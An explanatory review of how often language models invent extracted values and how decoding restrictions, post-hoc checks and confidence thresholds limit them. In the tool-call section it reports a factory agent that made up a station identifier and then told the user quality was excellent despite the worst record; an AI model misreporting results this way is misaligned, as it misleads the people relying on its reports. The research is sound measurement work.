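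For models with full attention, much of the benefit comes from better training of the layers beneath the copy layer. During training, corrections flow back through the output layer, which compresses a signal about 49,152 tokens into a few hundred numbers and loses over 99% of the signal's size. The copy layer provides a second, less compressed route. When Godey and Artzi blocked corrections along that route in a small model but let the copy layer keep contributing to the output, the improvement in loss shrank from 0.031 to 0.008, so about three quarters of the gain came from better training of the layers underneath. Those layers also needed fewer induction heads, 4 instead of 13 to 15 in one test with the larger models.

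The copy layer adds little overhead, with about 0.5% more parameters and decoding steps up to 4% slower. But the largest model trained with it has 1.7 billion parameters, so its benefits in the far larger leading models of 2026 are unknown.

Godey and Artzi tested text prediction, general knowledge, mathematics, code, instruction following and retrieval, but did not measure hallucination or faithfulness to a source. The hidden-number test comes closest. The sliding-window model scored 99.4% on it, so at most 0.6% of its answers gave a wrong number. But every prompt in that test contains a number to find. A simple way to measure invention would be to remove the number and count how often the model still gives one.

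## How often do current language models extract values that the source does not contain?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report hallucination rates from under 1% to 43%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they count as a hallucination, which can include a reworded quotation, a misread digit or a made-up database identifier.

### Quotations that don't match the text

The most direct test is to have a model quote a source and then search the source for the quotation. *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) tested 14 open models this way on transcripts of real speech, each either one sentence or five consecutive sentences long. The models had to return the words that express the speaker's emotion. A span counted as hallucinated if it did not appear word for word in the transcript, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

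On single sentences, the highest rates were 16.3% for Phi-4-mini, 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.3% for Llama 3.2 3B. All three models are small, but size alone doesn't explain the result, because the Qwen models generally had the lowest rates and one of them has only 1.7 billion parameters. That model did badly on the five-sentence passages, however.

Sampath and colleagues also used a prompt format in which models had to write out the whole text and put markers around the emotional words. Rates were at most 5%, but the format may not explain this, because they used it only with models of 14 billion parameters or more, which excluded the three worst models.

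The figures of 12% to 16% probably overstate how often models invent text, because an exact search also flags quotations in which the model has corrected the speaker's grammar. Longer spans are more likely to be changed in this way. For example, the correct span "I would like to state my utter disgust" has eight words. If each word had a 2% chance of being changed, a span of that length would fail the test 15% of the time.

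The rate also leaves out a mistake that matters more for slot filling, which is returning a span when there is nothing to extract. In the five-sentence passages, 42.5% of the sentences were neutral, but some models marked emotional words in up to half of these neutral sentences. If the model quotes the words exactly, they don't count as hallucinated.

### How fuzzy matching changes the rate

Fuzzy matching tolerates small differences by scoring how similar two strings are. A common score is

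$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of characters that match in order and $T$ is the total number of characters in both strings. A developer sets a threshold and flags anything below it.

Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, used fuzzy matching to check Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model read research papers and extracted facts, for example that the climate model CESM2 contains the atmosphere model CAM6. With each fact it returned a supporting passage, and a program compared that passage with the text of the paper. The table gives the share of facts whose passage fell below the threshold:

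| Similarity threshold | All passages | Without passages that interpret tables or figures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.74% | 1.44% |
| 75% | 6.79% | 1.04% |
| 70% | 6.14% | 0.63% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 70% cuts the rate for all passages by about a fifth. Leaving out tables and figures cuts it by more than four fifths at any threshold. Acharya and colleagues explain that Gemini and the program that turned the papers into text often read the same table differently. A mismatch doesn't show which was wrong. The right-hand column is therefore a reasonable estimate for running text, but it doesn't measure how often Gemini invents numbers when it reads a table.

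Some tolerance was necessary because the prompt included an instruction for Gemini to replace words like "it" and "this model" with full names. An exact search would have flagged passages that simply followed this instruction.

But a fuzzy match on a long passage can't verify the values inside it. One of the paper's examples reads "CESM2 uses CAM6 as its atmospheric component to simulate large-scale atmospheric circulation." If a model changed CAM6 to CAM5, the 93-character sentence would still be 99% similar to the original and would pass at every threshold in the table. Fuzzy matching also misjudges short values. "16:00" and "18:00" are 80% similar although they are different times, while "four" and "4" have a similarity of zero although they are the same number.

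A failed match doesn't prove that the fact is wrong either. In the run over all 2,000 papers, the matching step removed 1,014 facts, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged 835 of them correct. This evidence is limited because the judge received the passage that Gemini 2.5 Pro had supplied and not the paper, so it could have accepted an invented fact that an invented passage supported.

### Invented, misread or left blank

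Separating invented values from other mistakes requires examining the mistakes, as Pelgrom and Grahn (2025) did for GPT-4o and the open model ARIA in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*. Both models read images of 3,000 Swedish receipts. For each receipt, the study checked five fields against an answer key: the date, total, tax, shop name and company registration number. That makes 15,000 fields per model.

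Pelgrom and Grahn put every mistake into one of three groups. An identification mistake is a blank or the wrong piece of information. A presentation mistake is the right information with an error in it, such as a 3 for an 8. The third group, which they call skewed training data, contains values that can fairly be called invented, since they are clearly not misreadings and Pelgrom and Grahn trace them to the model's training.

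| Type of mistake | GPT-4o | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 138 (21%) | 4,124 (85%) |
| Presentation | 403 (63%) | 605 (12%) |
| Invented | 103 (16%) | 129 (3%) |
| All mistakes | 644 | 4,858 |
| Invented, as a share of all 15,000 fields | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o and ARIA invented values at nearly the same rate per field. Invented values make up a much larger share of GPT-4o's mistakes only because ARIA made so many mistakes of other kinds. About three quarters of ARIA's mistakes were fields left blank.

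Most of the invented values were in fields with a fixed format. Registration numbers account for 94 of GPT-4o's 103 invented values, and dates account for 110 of ARIA's 129. On registration numbers, GPT-4o erred mostly by inventing values (94 invented, 17 left blank), while ARIA erred mostly by omitting them (5 invented, 1,845 left blank). Slot gates face the same trade-off between inventing values and omitting them.

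The rates of 0.7% and 0.9% are low, but they depend on a narrow definition. It excludes presentation mistakes, such as reading a total of 180 as 130, even though the source doesn't contain 130 either. Counting all of these mistakes as hallucinated values would raise the rates to 3.4% for GPT-4o and 4.9% for ARIA. Some are harmless misspellings, so the most useful figure for each model lies between its two rates.

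A more serious limitation is that Pelgrom and Grahn excluded every mismatch where the answer key had no entry. If a receipt showed no registration number and the model made one up, the mistake did not count, so the study measures invention only where there was a value to extract.

String similarity could not pick out the invented values. Pelgrom and Grahn scored each wrong answer against the right one with the Ratcliff/Obershelp method, which also uses the formula $2M/T$. Every identification mistake scored below 60%, and every presentation mistake scored 60% or more. But most invented values also scored 60% or more (83% for GPT-4o and 95% for ARIA). This is not very surprising, since even two unrelated dates such as 2024-03-15 and 2024-11-28 score 60%. "Curry House" scores 61% against "Curry Garden", so this method would group it with the misspellings.

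### When a correct value has no citation

Invented values are easier to catch when a system shows where each value came from. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 14 systems do this, using a benchmark of 370 business documents (4,869 pages) such as invoices, tax forms and lists of creditors. Its publisher, LlamaIndex, also sells the system that ranked first, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, which is a reason to treat the ranking with some caution.

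At page level, a value counts as grounded if it is correct and the system cites the right page. At word level, the system must also draw a box around the value, and the box has to overlap a correct one closely enough:

$$\frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}} \ge 0.5$$

LlamaExtract Agentic Plus had the best word-level F1, at 46.4%, but its page-level F1 was 84.9%. Both scores require a correct value, so the 38.5-point gap comes from correct values that were on the cited page but had no sufficiently accurate box. Suppose a system draws its box around all of "Total: 180.00", and the number fills 40% of the box. The overlap is 0.4, so the value fails the word-level test, although a person checking it would find the number immediately.

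Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows even more clearly that a missing citation doesn't prove a value was hallucinated. Running GPT-5.5, it reached an F1 of 93.6% for the values and zero for grounding, because it returned no citations. Rejecting every uncited value would discard all of its output, most of which was correct. A citation doesn't prove that a value is right either, since a system can locate a number correctly and still misread it.

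Under the benchmark's scoring rules, a value in a field that should be blank is a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues don't report these cases separately from other errors, but their precision figures set an upper limit on the rate. On average, 4.2% of the fields that LlamaExtract Agentic Plus returned were wrong for any reason, as were 4.7% of those that Codex returned. These figures count a correct blank as a correct answer, so the limit would be higher if it covered only the fields that the systems filled.

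The published examples contain several different errors. Lift 9B, a small open model, changed the street name "Philadelphia Pike" to the plausible but hallucinated "Philadelphia Pkwy". Codex wrote the company name "ALTO NORTHPOINT, LP" without its spaces. GPT-5.4 Nano copied the heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as a patient's name. Another system, Datalab, filled a blank status field with the status of a whole insurance claim. The last two values both appear in the document, but the systems assigned them to the wrong fields.

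On documents of more than 50 pages, omission was a much bigger problem than invention for some systems. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7% on these documents but a recall of 26.5%, because it left out most of the records.

### Constraints that nobody asked for

Some requests imply a value without stating it. A user might write "Place the service on the node with the lowest memory utilization", where a node is one of the computers that could run the service. The number has to come from measurements of those computers. Islam and Calheiros (2026), in *Intent Engine*, built a system that turns such requests into exact constraints for the software that assigns services to computers. It works in four steps:

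1. A language model extracts the constraints into a fixed format that allows nine properties, such as memory capacity and bandwidth.
2. An ordinary program checks them. It rejects the whole request if a constraint uses an unsupported property or unit, or if two constraints conflict, for example by requiring memory use of at least 70% and at most 60%.
3. Numbers that the user stated go straight through. For words like "lowest", the system retrieves relevant measurements, and the language model fills in the number.
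4. A last check makes sure that the fields, units and values have the right form.

Islam and Calheiros compared this with four ways of prompting a model to write the constraints directly. The table gives the share of 716 responses with each kind of error for GPT-4.1 mini, leaving out one prompt that did about as badly as the plain one:

| Method | Unsupported constraint | Wrong or missing value | Wrong format |
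|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (zero-shot) | 30.5% | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| Prompt with examples | 15.4% | 26.0% | 0.1% |
| Prompt with examples and written reasoning | 13.4% | 26.1% | 0.6% |
| Intent Engine | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.4% |

The system reduced unsupported constraints by 97.2% compared with the plain prompt, from 218 responses to 6. Wrong or missing values fell less, by 60.7%, from 140 to 55. The plain prompt is a weak baseline, but the system also reduced these errors by 94% and 71%, respectively, compared with the prompt that included examples and reasoning.

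Adding examples to the prompt made wrong values more common. This may be a side effect of the counting method, which counts a wrong value only if the rest of the constraint matches the correct answer. When a prompt helps the model find more of the right constraints, the model has more chances to get a value wrong.

Most of the remaining errors concern values, and the system was much worse at looking values up than at copying them. Its F1 was 1.0 on the simplest requests, which each state a single constraint outright. For values it had to look up, F1 was 0.62 to 0.71 with retrieval and zero without it.

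Parts of this pipeline resemble a gate. The check in step 2 can return nothing, as a slot gate can, but it tests whether a constraint is allowed, not whether the user asked for it. If the language model added "CPU use below 60%" to a request that never mentioned the CPU, the constraint would pass. Step 3 is closer to a hard copy gate, since a fixed rule decides whether a number comes from the request or from the measurements. But the system has no copy layer, and the language model writes the number in both cases, so it isn't strictly gated extraction. The study didn't test the system without step 2, so it is unclear how much of the 97.2% comes from the check.

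Of the dataset's 716 requests, 195 were invalid, and the right response to them was to produce no constraints, which is close to leaving a slot empty. Some of these requests were too vague to contain a value, such as "Place the service somewhere sensible with good performance." Islam and Calheiros report that the system rejected 192 of the 195 (98.5%).

### Values made up for tool calls

A language model that uses a tool, such as a restaurant's booking service, has to fill in the tool's arguments, which serve the same purpose as slots. If the tool requires a time and the user hasn't given one, it can ask for one or make one up.

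The highest rate comes from a similar situation in a factory. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a user asked an agent running Qwen3-32B for "non-conformance trends for the bonding station". The search tool needed the station's identifier, which the user had not supplied, and accepted any text. The agent made up a plausible identifier, the search returned no rows, and the agent reported that quality was excellent, although the station had the worst record on the line that week.

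A controlled experiment then found that the model made up 43% of the identifiers in 72 tool calls. With so few calls, the true rate could plausibly be from 32% to 55%, assuming one identifier per call. The tools also put no restrictions on their arguments, so the figure isn't a general rate for tool use.

Agents often fail to recover from such errors. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) reports that hallucinated arguments lowered task success by more than 12% in most cases, compared with less than 8% when the agent chose the wrong tool. Agents usually noticed a wrong tool and picked another, but they tended to trust the result of a call with a wrong argument.

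A model can also invent the tool's answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies what models do when a request needs an exact value that only a tool can supply, and the tool returns something unusable. Its definition of fabrication includes reading missing data as zero or "none", which is close to what the factory agent did with its empty search result. The paper points out that earlier evaluations don't distinguish an invented answer from an honest report of failure, because neither contains the requested value.

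None of these figures comes from a test that removes a required value from the user's request.

### Which rates can be compared

The rates have different denominators as well as different definitions:

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampath and colleagues | Span that an exact search can't find | Returned spans | 12.3% to 16.3% (three worst models) |
| Acharya and colleagues | Passage below the similarity threshold | Extracted facts | 0.6% to 7.7% |
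| Pelgrom and Grahn | Value that is not a misreading or a mix-up | Fields | 0.7% and 0.9% |
| Islam and Calheiros | Unsupported constraint | Responses | 0.8% |
| *The Semantic Training Gap* | Made-up identifier | Identifiers in tool calls | 43% |

Comparisons within a study are mostly sound. GPT-4o and ARIA processed the same receipts, and Intent Engine was tested on the same requests as the prompts it was compared with. The page-level and word-level scores of one system are also comparable. However, results for the two prompt formats in the emotion study are not comparable, because the study tested each format on a different set of models.

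Rates from different studies can't be meaningfully compared without adjustment. GPT-4o's reported rate is about twenty times lower than Phi-4-mini's, but the emotion study would also count misspellings and misread digits. Including those mistakes on the receipts raises GPT-4o's rate about fivefold. In the climate study, the choice of threshold and the treatment of tables change the rate by a factor of twelve for the same model and papers. Rates per response also differ from rates per value, since one response can contain several values.

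The software around a model can affect the measured rate as much as the definition does. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they gave answers without the tool results they needed in 0% to 42.5% of the runs it examined. Much of this happened because models often wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the test program accepted the answer before running the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this program and in 93.5% with the model's standard interface.

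GPT-4o and ARIA date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini from 2025, so the low rates in the table may already be too high for the best models of late 2026. The closest figure for a slot that the user left empty is the three wrongly accepted requests out of 195, but it comes from a system with its own checks rather than a language model alone.

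## Can hallucinated values be ruled out, and at what cost?

A developer can rule out values from outside the source by letting the model return only text that appears in the source. This also rules out some correct values, and the model can still put a copied value in the wrong slot. Developers can instead check values after the model writes them, or accept only those likely to be correct and send the rest to a person.

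### Decoding restricted to the source

Span extraction stays within the source because it outputs two positions instead of words. A generator can also stay within the source if its decoder blocks every token that would produce text not found there. Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Search Engines*, built a search engine this way. A language model generates a phrase that must occur somewhere in a collection of documents, and the engine returns the documents that contain it. In their example, a model that has generated "carbon" can continue only with "tax", "dioxide" or "atom".

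For a slot value, the method works like this:

1. Find every place in the source where the value written so far occurs. At the start, every position counts.
2. List the tokens that come next in those places. Once the value has at least one token, add the end marker.
3. Set the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of exactly zero.
4. Write one of the remaining tokens, and repeat until the model writes the end marker.

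If $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens, the new probabilities are

$$P'(w) = \begin{cases} P(w)/Z & \text{if } w \text{ is allowed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This procedure makes it impossible for the model to write a word from outside the source, which a soft copy gate can only make very improbable. It also prevents the model from stitching together separate parts of the source, because every partial value must occur there as a continuous string. In the booking request, the model can follow "Curry" only with "Garden" or the end marker, so it can't write "Curry House". Step 1 has to search for the whole partial value. If it searched only for the last word, the second "Garden" in the request would let the model write "Curry Garden House".

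The restriction takes little computation, even for large collections. Bevilacqua and colleagues used an FM-index, a compressed index that lists the possible next tokens. *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) uses the same index and notes that the computation needed for this step doesn't depend on the size of the collection. A 16-word booking request is short enough for an ordinary search.

### What the restriction does not guarantee

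The booking request contains 133 different strings of one or more words, and none of them is a time of day. A restricted model therefore can't write "18:00", but it may still have to write something. Suppose that without the restriction it gives "18:00" a probability of 90%, "none" 6%, "four" 3% and other words from the request 1%. If the developers have kept "none" as an allowed output, its probability rises to 60% and the slot stays empty. If they haven't, "four" rises to 75%, and the restriction replaces a hallucinated value with a misassigned one.

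The restriction also doesn't determine where a value should end, because "Curry" and "Curry Garden for four" both occur in the request. In tests of exact copying, Zhang and colleagues found that current models sometimes replace a token in the middle of a span or copy past the span's end. In correct copies, the next source token usually scored well above its closest rival, while both kinds of error occurred where the scores were close.

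Restricted decoding would remove most of the replacements but not the overruns, because it always allows the next source token. Zhang and colleagues instead add a small learned correction to the lead, which can favour either continuing or stopping. Across three models, this raised the share of exact copies by a relative 35% or so. It doesn't guarantee exact copies, however, because the model can still write other tokens.

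The restriction also doesn't keep values in the right slots. *1-PAGER* (2023) comes closest to linking one output to another. Once its model has written "Ten Commandments", it can take the next keyword only from documents that contain that phrase. A similar rule could ensure that all the values for one invoice come from that invoice, but it wouldn't stop a model from confusing the restaurant with the taxi destination when both appear in a single request.

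### Restricting current language models

Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, applied a restriction of this kind to the spans that current models return. With their method, LogitMatch, no span failed to match the text, and performance stayed about the same.

A copied "Garden" could still come from either occurrence of the word in the request. Štulc and Drchal (2026) remove this ambiguity in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* by having the model rewrite the whole input and put tags around the spans it selects. At each step the model can write only the next piece of the input or part of a valid tag, so the tag's position shows which occurrence it selected and grounds the value without a separate search.

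In tests of six open models on tasks such as finding names, answers in legal passages and errors in translations, the guarantee failed in 56 of 255,312 outputs (0.022%), all because the model didn't finish its answer. Given the same prompts without the restriction, the models changed the input text in 34.6% of outputs.

Štulc and Drchal also asked models to list spans and to copy a few words of context from the input for each. For 8.5% of these spans, the context did not occur in the input. Forcing the list into a valid format didn't help (the figure was then 9.2%), because a format can ensure that a value looks like a time but not that the user said it.

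Even so, the unrestricted lists were more accurate on four of the six datasets, and the two methods were about equally accurate on the other two. When the model rewrites the input, it passes every possible span and tags too many of them. In news text, 12.8% of the spans it tagged this way had the right label but the wrong boundaries, compared with 3.7% for the lists. It also labelled 31.7% of the organizations whose boundaries it marked correctly as places. Štulc and Drchal warn that users who take exact copying as a sign of correctness would trust wrong labels and boundaries.

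The method also needs the model's token scores, which text-only chat services don't provide. Models without a reasoning step had to generate 3.6 times as many tokens for long legal passages as for the lists.

### What strict copying costs

Early dialogue trackers seemed to lose a lot of accuracy when they were restricted to copying. Wu and colleagues compared TRADE, which can also generate words from a vocabulary, with SpanPtr, a pointer network that can only select spans. On MultiWOZ, TRADE reached a joint goal accuracy of 48.62% and SpanPtr 30.28%. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to values that the user expresses in other words, such as "inexpensive" when the label is "cheap".

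That example can explain only a small part of the gap. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *From Machine Reading Comprehension to Dialogue State Tracking*, counted how often each slot's value occurs word for word in the conversation, using the corrected MultiWOZ 2.1. For restaurant price ranges the figure was 97.8%. Other slots varied widely:

| Slot | Values that occur word for word |
|---|---|
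| Train day | 99.3% |
| Restaurant, number of people | 99.1% |
| Restaurant, booking time | 97.2% |
| Restaurant name | 93.9% |
| Taxi destination | 87.9% |
| Taxi departure time | 81.1% |
| Hotel type | 61.1% |

The hotel parking and internet slots were almost as low as hotel type, at 63.1% and 62.1%. They take values such as "yes", but a user is more likely to say "make sure it has parking".

Small losses add up when a request fills several slots. The example booking has slots for a restaurant name, a number of people, a time and a taxi destination. If all four slots were filled and the rates were independent, all four values would appear word for word in about 80% of conversations. A tracker that only copied could therefore get at most about 80% of such bookings fully right, even with perfect pointers.

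Differences between the models probably account for much of the remaining gap. In tests by Heck and colleagues, TripPy scored 42.63% on MultiWOZ 2.1 with span extraction alone, compared with 45.60% for TRADE, a gap of 3 points instead of 18. TripPy also had a stronger encoder. Adding its other two ways of copying, which recover many implied values, raised its score to 49.23%, above TRADE's.

TripPy still needs help matching the values it extracts to their normalized forms. In this test, Heck and colleagues provided that help during scoring by accepting any known variant of a label, such as "center" for "centre". A booking system does not have this scoring step, and its database may recognize only one spelling.

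Gao and colleagues put the normalization into the tracker. If an extracted span isn't on the list of known values for its slot, their program replaces it with the closest one by edit distance, the number of single-character changes between two strings. This works for spelling variants but can choose a value with a very different meaning. "Inexpensive" is only two deletions away from "expensive" but at least six changes from "cheap", so a tracker that extracted it would record the opposite of what the user wanted. "Four" is equally far from "4" and "8", so edit distance can't distinguish the right value from the wrong one.

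Their system can avoid the first problem by treating price as a multiple-choice question. It uses multiple choice for slots with few possible values and span extraction for the rest, and scored 49.48% on MultiWOZ 2.1, compared with 45.96% for TRADE and 29.09% for SpanPtr. For numbers, a fixed conversion table would be safer than edit distance, and the system could still link "4" to the word "four" in the request.

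### Checking values after the model has written them

Checking values after generation lets the model normalize them freely, but the checker then has to recognize different forms of the same value. *From Judgments to Issues* converts the legal citations in both the judgment and the model's output to standard identifiers before comparing them, so a citation can pass even if the model has written it differently. The check can't detect a citation attached to the wrong issue, though, and one judgment often decides several unrelated issues.

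*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* makes the most ambitious claim for checking. It comes from FlowX.AI, a company that sells software for building AI agents, and argues that a model will always be able to hallucinate, so the surrounding system should keep its hallucinations from reaching users. The paper's system, HALO, combines checks against the source with a second language model that acts as a judge, and it withholds answers that score too low.

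For an amount on an invoice, the source check adds up four weighted tests:

| Test | Weight |
|---|---|
| The exact amount occurs in the document | 0.30 |
| It stands next to the expected label, such as "Total Due:" | 0.40 |
| It has the form of an amount of money | 0.15 |
| It is within a plausible range | 0.15 |

In the paper's example, the correct total of 1,234.56 euros scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and returns 1,243.56, that value passes only the last two tests and scores 0.30. A real amount from elsewhere on the invoice would score 0.60, since only the label is missing.

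The published test is much less convincing. It uses a simplified version of the source check on 2,700 responses from the RAGTruth collection, written by older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The checker had to flag each response that contained a hallucination. Precision is the share of flagged responses that were hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated responses that it flagged. The last column is a calculation from the paper's figures:

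| Type of response | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if it flagged every response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a record | 65.4% | 95.2% | 0.776 | 0.78 |
| Summaries | 26.6% | 47.5% | 0.341 | 0.37 |
| Answers to questions | 20.7% | 91.2% | 0.338 | 0.30 |

The F1 of 0.776 on structured data mostly reflects how common hallucinations were in that group, though the paper presents it as evidence that the check works well there. The figures imply that about 64% of the 900 record descriptions contained a hallucination, and that the checker flagged about 840 of the 900. Flagging every description would have given about the same F1.

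A fairer measure is how often the checker ranks a hallucinated response as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 66.7% of the time for record descriptions and about 57% for the other two types, so the check is only weakly informative. Exact matching alone did almost as well overall, with an F1 of 0.551 against the checker's 0.556.

Withholding the more suspicious half of the responses raised the share without hallucinations from 65.1% to 76.0%. Almost a quarter of the remaining responses still contained a hallucination, which is far from the zero in the title. The paper says that "containment is not elimination" and that some errors will get through.

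The language-model judges did better than the source check, ranking a hallucinated response as more suspicious about 85% of the time. Averaging a judge's score with the source check's score didn't improve this. According to the paper, combining independent checks leaves fewer errors than either check alone, but this test doesn't yet show that benefit.

The test may understate how well the check would work for slot filling. A response can contain many claims, and most aren't single values that a program can look up. Writing a description from a record is also the reverse of extracting a record from text. However, the paper offers no better evidence for extraction. Its insurance example, in which the hallucination rate falls from 28% to 8%, is hypothetical.

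### Accepting only values that are likely to be correct

A system can also control how many errors it accepts without ruling out any particular value. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested this on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. An automatic comparison with the answer key counted 49.0% of the fields as correct. This is somewhat too low, because human annotators judged 21% of the supposed errors to be correct. If that share holds throughout, the true figure is about 60%.

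A program could locate 60.7% of the values in the source. These grounded values were correct 35 percentage points more often than the others, which implies that about 63% of grounded values and 28% of the rest were correct. Grounding helps, but a rule that accepted every grounded value would still be wrong more than a third of the time by the automatic count.

Gurram therefore combines several signals into one confidence score, including the model's stated confidence, how well its answers agree across three runs, and how well the source text supports the value. If a value matches several places equally well, the method divides its support by the number of matches. A "2" that occurs eight times on a receipt gets one eighth of the support of a value that occurs once, since most of those matches are coincidences.

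The next step is to choose how high the score must be. The developer decides on an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, such as 10%, and takes a set of fields with known answers. The system then uses the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{errors among accepted fields}}{1 + \text{accepted fields}} \le \alpha$$

With 100 accepted fields and 9 errors, the left side is 10/101, or 9.9%, so the threshold is acceptable. A tenth error would raise it to 10.9%, and the system would have to be stricter. The extra 1 keeps a threshold from passing just because a handful of fields happened to be correct.

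This simple rule can fail on real documents in three ways:

- Errors cluster. One badly read receipt can produce many wrong fields, so the fields provide only about half as much evidence as their number suggests.
- A developer may train the confidence score on the same fields that set the threshold. With a flexible score, the error rate was then 12.7% instead of 10%, and it exceeded the target in 95% of trials.
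- Many fields may have the same score. The system has to accept or reject them together, and in one case this left almost nothing it could safely accept.

Gurram offers four versions with different guarantees. The table gives their results for a target of 10%, averaged over 40 random splits of the receipts:

| Guarantee | Condition | Fields accepted | Errors among them | Trials above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
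| At most 10% errors on average, learned score | New fields resemble a random draw from the same pool | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| The same, simpler score | The same | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| At most 10% errors in each group of fields, with 90% confidence | Errors in different fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| At most 10% errors for the average receipt in each group, with 90% confidence | Receipts are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

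The last two versions group values by how well the source supports them. Only the last version's condition fits documents, since fields on the same receipt share the same faults. It is also the least useful, because it accepted nothing in 47.5% of trials. Correcting for clustering makes the third version more defensible but lowers the share of accepted fields to 14.0%.

The first version is the most practical. Out of 1,000 fields, it would accept 318, of which about 31 would be wrong by the automatic count. A person would have to review the other 682, including about 200 that were already correct. Errors may be rarer than the automatic count implies, since human annotators found only 2 mistakes among 149 accepted fields.

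The method also kept errors below 10% on average when Gurram tried it on two other models without further tuning. But it accepted only 16.7% of the fields from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.9% from an open Qwen model, because their confidence signals were weaker. On a collection of easier forms, it accepted 49.1% of Sonnet's fields.

Any of these guarantees could fail for a new kind of receipt, because its fields wouldn't come from the same pool. They also cover only the values the system accepts, so they don't limit how many values the model leaves out.

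### The same booking under each strategy

The strategies catch different errors when applied to the booking request. The table covers the case where restricted decoding allows "none", the later check searches for the whole value, and the confidence score uses signals like Gurram's.

| Value returned | Restricted decoding | Check after generation | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Curry House" as the restaurant | Prevents it | Flags it | Probably sends it to a person |
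| "18:00" as the booking time | Prevents it, but may substitute "four" | Flags it | Probably sends it to a person |
| "Curry Garden" as the taxi destination | Allows it | Accepts it | Catches it only if other signals are weak |
| "4" as the number of people | Prevents it, although it is correct | Flags it unless the program converts numbers | May send it to a person unnecessarily |

In a live conversation, the person who reviews doubtful values could be the user, who knows where the taxi should go.

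Combining the strategies may help less than the table suggests. If a decoder can write only text from the source, a later search will find every value it returns, so the search adds no protection. Grounding also becomes less useful as a confidence signal, because every value has a match. If the model wrongly copies "four" from the source as the booking time, the value passes both the restriction and the search. Only a slot gate or a check of the value's meaning could still catch the error.
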